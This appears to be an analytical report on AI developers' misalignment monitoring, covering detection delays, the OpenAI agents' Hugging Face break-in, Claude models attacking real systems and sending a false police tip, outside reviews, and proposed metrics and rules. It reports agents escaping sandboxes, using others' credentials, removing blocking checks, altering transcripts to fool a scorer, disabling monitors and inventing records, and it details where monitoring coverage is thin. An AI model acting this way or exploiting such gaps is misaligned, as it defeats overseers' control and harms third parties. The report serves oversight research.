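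Monitoring has also led Anthropic to change a model's training. In February 2026 the company noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that had not yet learned these habits.

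Coverage was much thinner elsewhere. Diario TI reports that Anthropic reviewed part of its traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and that this part included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models attacked real systems. At that rate, a single bad transcript has a one-in-500 chance of review. With *k* bad transcripts, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.998ᵏ

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and the chance that the sample included at least one of them was about 0.8%. An incident would have to leave traces in about 347 transcripts for the sample to have a better-than-even chance of including one.

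### How long detection took

The table lists incidents with public dates. The delay is the time from the start of the activity to when the developer noticed it.

| Incident | Misalignment monitor running? | Start | Noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | No | Internet access on 8 July, first break-in on 11 July | 19 July | 11 days from internet access, 8 from the break-in |
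| OpenAI model reaches the internet through DNS | Yes | 20 September | 20 September | 15 minutes, with a person reviewing 3 minutes later |
| OpenAI agents and a Medicare portal | Unclear | June | August | About two months |
| Claude models attack real systems during tests | Usual monitoring absent, with some sampling afterwards | April, for the earliest | 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Claude sends a false report to Philadelphia police | Unclear | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

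A misalignment monitor is known to have been running in only one case, which was also the one detected fastest. During training, the model exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the alert came in time for staff to investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then halted training of its most capable models for 11 days.

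This is one case, and it occurred in frontier training, where OpenAI's arrangements for paging staff are strongest.

Anthropic found problems in its tests as soon as it looked for them. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that this first review covered more than 141,000 records and found three incidents.

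A later, much larger scan brought the total to four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At this scale, even one wrong flag per 100,000 transcripts would produce about 4,800 false alarms, and people would have to find the four real incidents among them.

The Philadelphia case involved a much less capable model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had instructed to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

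The police website's spam filter caught an AI model's false homicide tip before it reached investigators. Anthropic found the message ten weeks later and told the police after another nine days. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. A content classifier would probably not have helped, because the message reads like any other tip. It was harmful because no witness existed, and a monitor would need the agent's task as well as the text to detect that.

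### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's most serious known incident did not go entirely unnoticed while it developed. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, in a sandbox without the safeguards of a released product. They had turned an internal software service into a message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several warnings:

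| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team observes an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The leaders later responsible for detection and response don't learn how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool flags unusual network activity | Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
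| 5 July | Monitoring raises an alert after agents overload the service | OpenAI takes the service offline, revokes the agents' credentials and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the evaluation runs |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, two weeks after the on-call staff let the run continue and more than six weeks after the first sighting. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

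OpenAI's security tools monitored networks and accounts, but the company had no misalignment monitor active on these evaluations, so nothing was checking the agents' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Their reasoning did contain such signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that wrote, while considering the attack, "This is arguably unauthorized." When OpenAI later ran monitors over the training records, it found that probing of its infrastructure and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

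OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running to estimate what the expanded system would have done. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

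The replay shows that detection was possible, but it was an easy test. OpenAI had already used what it learned from investigating the incident to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved, so the monitor should do well when tested on the same incident. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

A replay also can't show that people would have acted on the alert. On 27 June responders had an alert and a correct explanation of where the activity came from, and they let it continue. An alert that quoted an agent's own doubts about authorisation might have persuaded them more than one about network traffic, but this is a guess.

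People have drawn opposite conclusions about monitoring from the incident. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes a talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany said it showed that containment and monitoring are "disproven". Henry replies that the monitoring of written reasoning did not fail, because it was not running. He is right about that kind of monitoring, but the earlier alerts still count against OpenAI's monitoring more broadly, since the company had working tools that pointed to the right evaluation.

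### What outside reviewers found

METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions, except those they note.

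The same two organisations also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August and published a summary on 22 October. They found gaps in coverage, and about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI. In March OpenAI had estimated that its monitoring missed under 0.1% of internal coding traffic. The two figures come from different months, and the 10% is an upper estimate. Still, a difference of about a hundredfold suggests that a company can overestimate how much traffic its monitor covers.

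OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one. METR first announced that OpenAI had fixed all of them, then corrected this a week later. The reviewers tested the version that existed on 21 July, so their findings don't show how well the later, expanded system works. They describe the exercise as a pilot, in which OpenAI could redact whatever it considered confidential.

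David Rein of METR tested part of Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks in March 2026 and also found gaps in its coverage. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. According to Diario TI, METR concluded that the risk from misaligned models is low, mainly because the models' capabilities are limited and not because the safeguards are strong. METR also noted that human review lagged by days. If METR is right, a low number of serious incidents so far would be weak evidence that the monitoring can handle more capable models.

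Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use happens where monitors run, but it publishes no percentages. The same article found no published outside review of Google DeepMind's monitoring. However, Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of misalignment among agents working inside the companies. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

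### Missing coverage, slow review or poor detection

One explanation for these failures is that the monitors are adequate, but companies failed to run them everywhere or to act on what they found. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. OpenAI had no misalignment monitor on the evaluation that led to Hugging Face. Anthropic's biological classifiers were absent from the contractors' platforms, and its cybersecurity tests fell under the 0.2% sample.

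Both companies had left evaluations exposed. Developers reduce safeguards during evaluations to measure what a model can do, and the two companies relied on the sandbox to contain the consequences. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Agents also have strong reasons to probe their surroundings during evaluations, because they face hard and sometimes impossible tasks thousands of times.

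Wider coverage takes more computation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the activity it checks. Coverage can also shrink while a system is in use. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that agents had weakened its misalignment monitoring in two cases during routine software work.

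Other problems came from slow or mistaken human decisions. OpenAI's staff let the June run continue. At Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic was by then creating environments faster than it could vet them. During a freeze that began in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them.

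Review is slow partly because detection is poor. OpenAI restricts paging because its monitors raise too many false alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false flags is more likely to dismiss the next one. If the monitors were more precise, the same staff could answer alerts at night and spend longer on each.

Monitors can also miss incidents that they cover. In a small sample of three incidents that Anthropic tested, running its existing monitor everywhere would have caught two. It would probably have missed the most serious one, the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning included excuses for what it was doing.

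Gaps in coverage therefore best explain where the known incidents occurred, and extending coverage was the right first fix. The claim that detection was already good enough has much less support. OpenAI's successful September alert and its replay are evidence for it, but the Mythos 5 result is evidence against it.

Both companies have made changes that address all three problems. Anthropic now runs a classifier during its internal cybersecurity evaluations that can block an escape attempt before the tool call takes effect, end the task and alert a person. It has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

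In August OpenAI set a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. By late October the company was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically. A system called Control Room can stop further model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November safety policy.

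With these limits, the slowest permitted response takes about an hour, nearly all of it spent on the alert and the human decision. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the break-in, but too slow to stop the message to the Philadelphia police, which took a single click.

Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitor for outside customers can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but does not routinely pass cases to human reviewers at OpenAI. If the airline ran an agent on an OpenAI model, its own staff would have to read those alerts. OpenAI also honours agreements not to retain some customers' data, which can leave the monitor with less context.

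### Cases that nobody found

The known incidents are a biased sample that overrepresents cases where misbehaviour was missed because no monitor read the transcript. When a company discovers that some transcripts weren't monitored, it often runs its monitors over them. This finds misbehaviour that had gone unread, but it tends to miss whatever the monitors can't detect.

Suppose 100 incidents occur on monitored traffic and 100 on unmonitored traffic, and the monitor has a recall of 70%. It catches 70 incidents live. The company later runs the same monitor over the unmonitored transcripts and finds another 70.

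| | Monitored traffic | Unmonitored traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Caught live | 70 | 0 |
| Found in the later scan | 0 | 70 |
| Never found | 30 | 30 |

The company would now know of 70 failures, all caused by missing coverage, and would have no example of poor detection, even though its monitor had missed 60 incidents. A scan with a different kind of monitor, or a check against network logs, would find some of those 60. Encouragingly, Anthropic's transcript review found the Mythos 5 incident, which its regular monitor would probably have missed.

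The transcripts may be unreliable. The agents in the Hugging Face incident believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. Henry reports that METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Any later review of the same transcripts could also miss them.

A company may also delay reporting an incident it knows about. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a case that OpenAI called similar to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that neither it nor the wider field has a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The count of public incidents therefore depends on what each company chooses to disclose and when, and a company that searches harder and publishes more will look worse than one that does neither.

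OpenAI also notes that its internal traffic reflects the work of its own researchers, so the findings may not apply to an airline or a hospital, and that safeguards that block actions prevent it from seeing what a model would have done next. To look for failures that ordinary traffic doesn't reveal, the company has other AI agents vary tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. In these audits, models have used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacements for lost records without telling the user. OpenAI can then test whether its monitors catch the same behaviour, which gives it some evidence about recall on failures not yet seen in its traffic.

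## How outsiders can judge a monitoring system

An outsider can't judge a company's monitoring by testing its model alone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on its model. For example, they depend on whether monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to worrying behaviour.

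### A safety case for a monitor

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. The developer makes the argument, and a reviewer looks for its weakest step.

In August 2026 OpenAI named monitoring as one of three safeguards for its more capable models, along with alignment and security measures. It might, for example, accept the risk of letting an agent work on its training code partly because a monitor would catch sabotage.

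Suppose the airline wants its agent to pay refunds without a supervisor, and relies on a monitor to catch improper payments. It would have to show four things:

- *Coverage.* The monitor reads every payment, including those that a second agent makes on the first one's behalf.
- *Detection.* The monitor flags improper payments, including disguised ones such as a refund split in two.
- *Response.* Someone reads the flag and stops the payment before the money leaves.
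- *Trust.* The agent can't switch the monitor off or mislead it, and the monitor doesn't overlook misconduct for reasons of its own.

One weak step is enough to let a payment through, so the success rates multiply. If the monitor reads 90% of improper payments and flags 80% of those, staff act on 75% of the flags, and 60% of their actions come in time, the airline stops

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.324

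or about a third of improper payments. The 90% has to refer to improper payments, not to all payments. A monitor that reads 99% of traffic could miss most of the misconduct if it happens mainly in the other 1%, and an agent that knew about the gap might use it on purpose.

Whether catching a third of misbehavior is good enough depends on how often the agent misbehaves and how much harm it does. An airline could probably afford to miss about seven of ten improper payments a year, but seven thefts of a frontier model's parameters would be a disaster. METR suggests using measurements of monitors' performance in this way to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs.

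### Apollo's claims about monitoring

On 19 November 2026 Apollo proposed six claims about monitoring that *embedded evaluators*, outside researchers working inside a company, could test. The proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), starts with these three:

1. Monitors run in every setting where the company uses its models internally.
2. Monitors would detect a *rogue internal deployment*, in which a model runs inside the company outside its control.
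3. The company can trust the monitors.

The monitor's trustworthiness needs a separate claim because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the same training flaw affected both the agent and the monitor, the monitor might miss the behaviour it should catch.

The proposal focuses on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. It leaves out containment, such as sandboxes and blocking. A company that satisfied all six claims would still need to show that it could limit the damage.

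Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the general approach, in which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and reports the results publicly. OpenAI also thinks evaluation reports are most useful when they specify which claim was tested. Precise claims are easier to check. A single unmonitored setting would disprove the first claim above, while hardly anything could disprove the claim that monitoring is "robust".

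### The pilot at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. Apollo's pilot tests an earlier set of claims, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says every developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern *subversion*, a model's attempts to undermine the means of aligning or controlling it or its successors:

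- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Someone would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends on how good the monitoring is, because monitors can miss attempts. Apollo will have access to the monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but it hasn't committed to testing all six monitoring claims.

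Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not ask them to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

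According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will receive relevant code, data and results from training runs, including available reasoning, and can query unfinished versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including cases that the company's monitors missed. That should provide some evidence about how well the monitors detect misbehaviour. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of the monitors, but they haven't settled its scope.

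In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Critics say the pilot falls well short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

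Before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff advised that a suspicious run did not need to stop. An assessor might learn why from internal messages, so the lack of access matters particularly for monitoring. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

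### Figures that companies could publish

Most outsiders will never get inside an AI company, so they need published figures. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 fellowship study, recommends what to report about asynchronous monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic test such monitoring with *synthetic attacks*, transcripts that they construct to contain the harmful actions a misaligned model might take. The study asks companies to publish:

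1. the share of model outputs that monitors check, for each type of deployment
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human review
3. the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate
4. the time between an attack and its detection

Human reviewers can see far fewer attacks than a monitor flags, because later filters may discard flagged transcripts. Suppose a monitor flags 95 of 100 synthetic attacks, a filter discards 30 of them, and reviewers escalate 52 of the remaining 65. The company could truthfully report a 95% detection rate even though only 52% of the attacks led to any action. GovAI found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer.

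The table applies the four measures to what the companies had disclosed by the end of October 2026, as reported by Diario TI and Business Today. An empty cell means no published figure is known.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs monitored | All frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal Codex use | Most high-risk internal use, with no percentage; some traffic sampled at 0.2% | |
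| Synthetic attacks sent to human review | | | |
| Share of those escalated | | | |
| Time to detection | 15 minutes in one real incident; about 30 minutes in a replay | 72 days for the false police tip; no typical figure | |

OpenAI's entry on coverage describes where its monitors are meant to run. The measured share of traffic they actually review would be more informative, because OpenAI's outside reviewers found that about 10% of Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed earlier in the year.

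OpenAI probably has some of the missing figures. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable them. Each detection time in the table comes from a single incident. An average over many incidents would still understate how long attacks go undetected, because it would leave out attacks that nobody ever detects.

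GovAI adds that the second and third figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The synthetic attacks also need to be numerous. To support a claim of 99% detection with 95% confidence, a company would have to test 299 independent attacks and miss none.

The list omits the false positive rate. A company could score 100% on the second measure by sending every transcript to human review, even if its reviewers had far too much to read. The third measure would reveal this problem only if the company mixed synthetic attacks into the ordinary queue without telling the reviewers which ones they were.

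### What rules and standards ask for

The main rules for frontier developers mention monitoring but don't ask for any of these detection figures.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the models that pose the greatest risks, calls for developers to keep gathering information about a model's risks after release (post-market monitoring). The chapter also lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as an example safeguard, but it sets no minimum recall.

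Article 72 of the AI Act separately requires providers of *high-risk* systems to collect and analyse performance data "throughout their lifetime", according to Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance*. High-risk is a legal category based mainly on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants. The airline's refund agent probably wouldn't qualify.

California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovery. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. However, the law doesn't directly require a developer to run a monitor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting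 deadline.

Legislators increasingly build companies' own safety frameworks into reporting requirements, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes. A developer's monitoring obligations then depend partly on what it chose to promise. Outsiders may also have to read more than one document. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models under the EU AI Act, while its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

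Six US companies signed an accord at the White House in September that includes a voluntary pledge to monitor whether AI systems follow human intentions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies also made a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

NIST AI 800-4, the US standards institute's March 2026 publication on monitoring, imposes no duties. In it, Rao and colleagues say that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology are still at an early stage. The challenges they list include identifying deceptive behaviour and detecting gradual changes in performance.

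They define monitoring as any measurement of a system that is in at least partial operation, and divide it into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. This definition is so broad that a company tracking only its service's response time would count as monitoring. It is also too narrow, because it excludes measurement before a system is in operation. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, so a duty to monitor that starts at deployment might not have applied.

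### Secrecy and privacy

Publishing detection rates could help people or models evade the monitors, but the risk varies between measures. An overall detection rate reveals an attacker's chances of success but not how to evade detection. A breakdown of coverage is more sensitive, because it shows where no monitor is running, and a future model could learn this from its training data. A developer could show the breakdown to an assessor in confidence and publish only whether each type of deployment met an agreed minimum.

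When a review is confidential, the company can control what the public learns. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring produced a 61-page internal report, but only a broad summary became public. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions and hadn't verified its fixes.

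Apollo's terms are better here because they let it explain how redactions affect its conclusions, though OpenAI may still remove the supporting evidence. A redacted review is fairly credible when it reports a flaw, because the company had reason to keep that flaw out. The review is much weaker evidence that no other flaws exist.

Monitoring also reduces the privacy of users and staff. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless ones to find 95 harmful ones. Monitors on internal coding agents read employees' work, and an assessor with access to Slack could read conversations unrelated to safety.

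An assessor can do much of the checking without reading anyone's private messages. They can measure detection and escalation with synthetic attacks, which contain no customer data, and calculate coverage from counts of monitored and unmonitored outputs. Investigating a real incident requires real logs, and OpenAI keeps none for some customers under its agreements with them. A company could report the share of its traffic covered by such agreements, so that readers know how much of its service nobody can review later.
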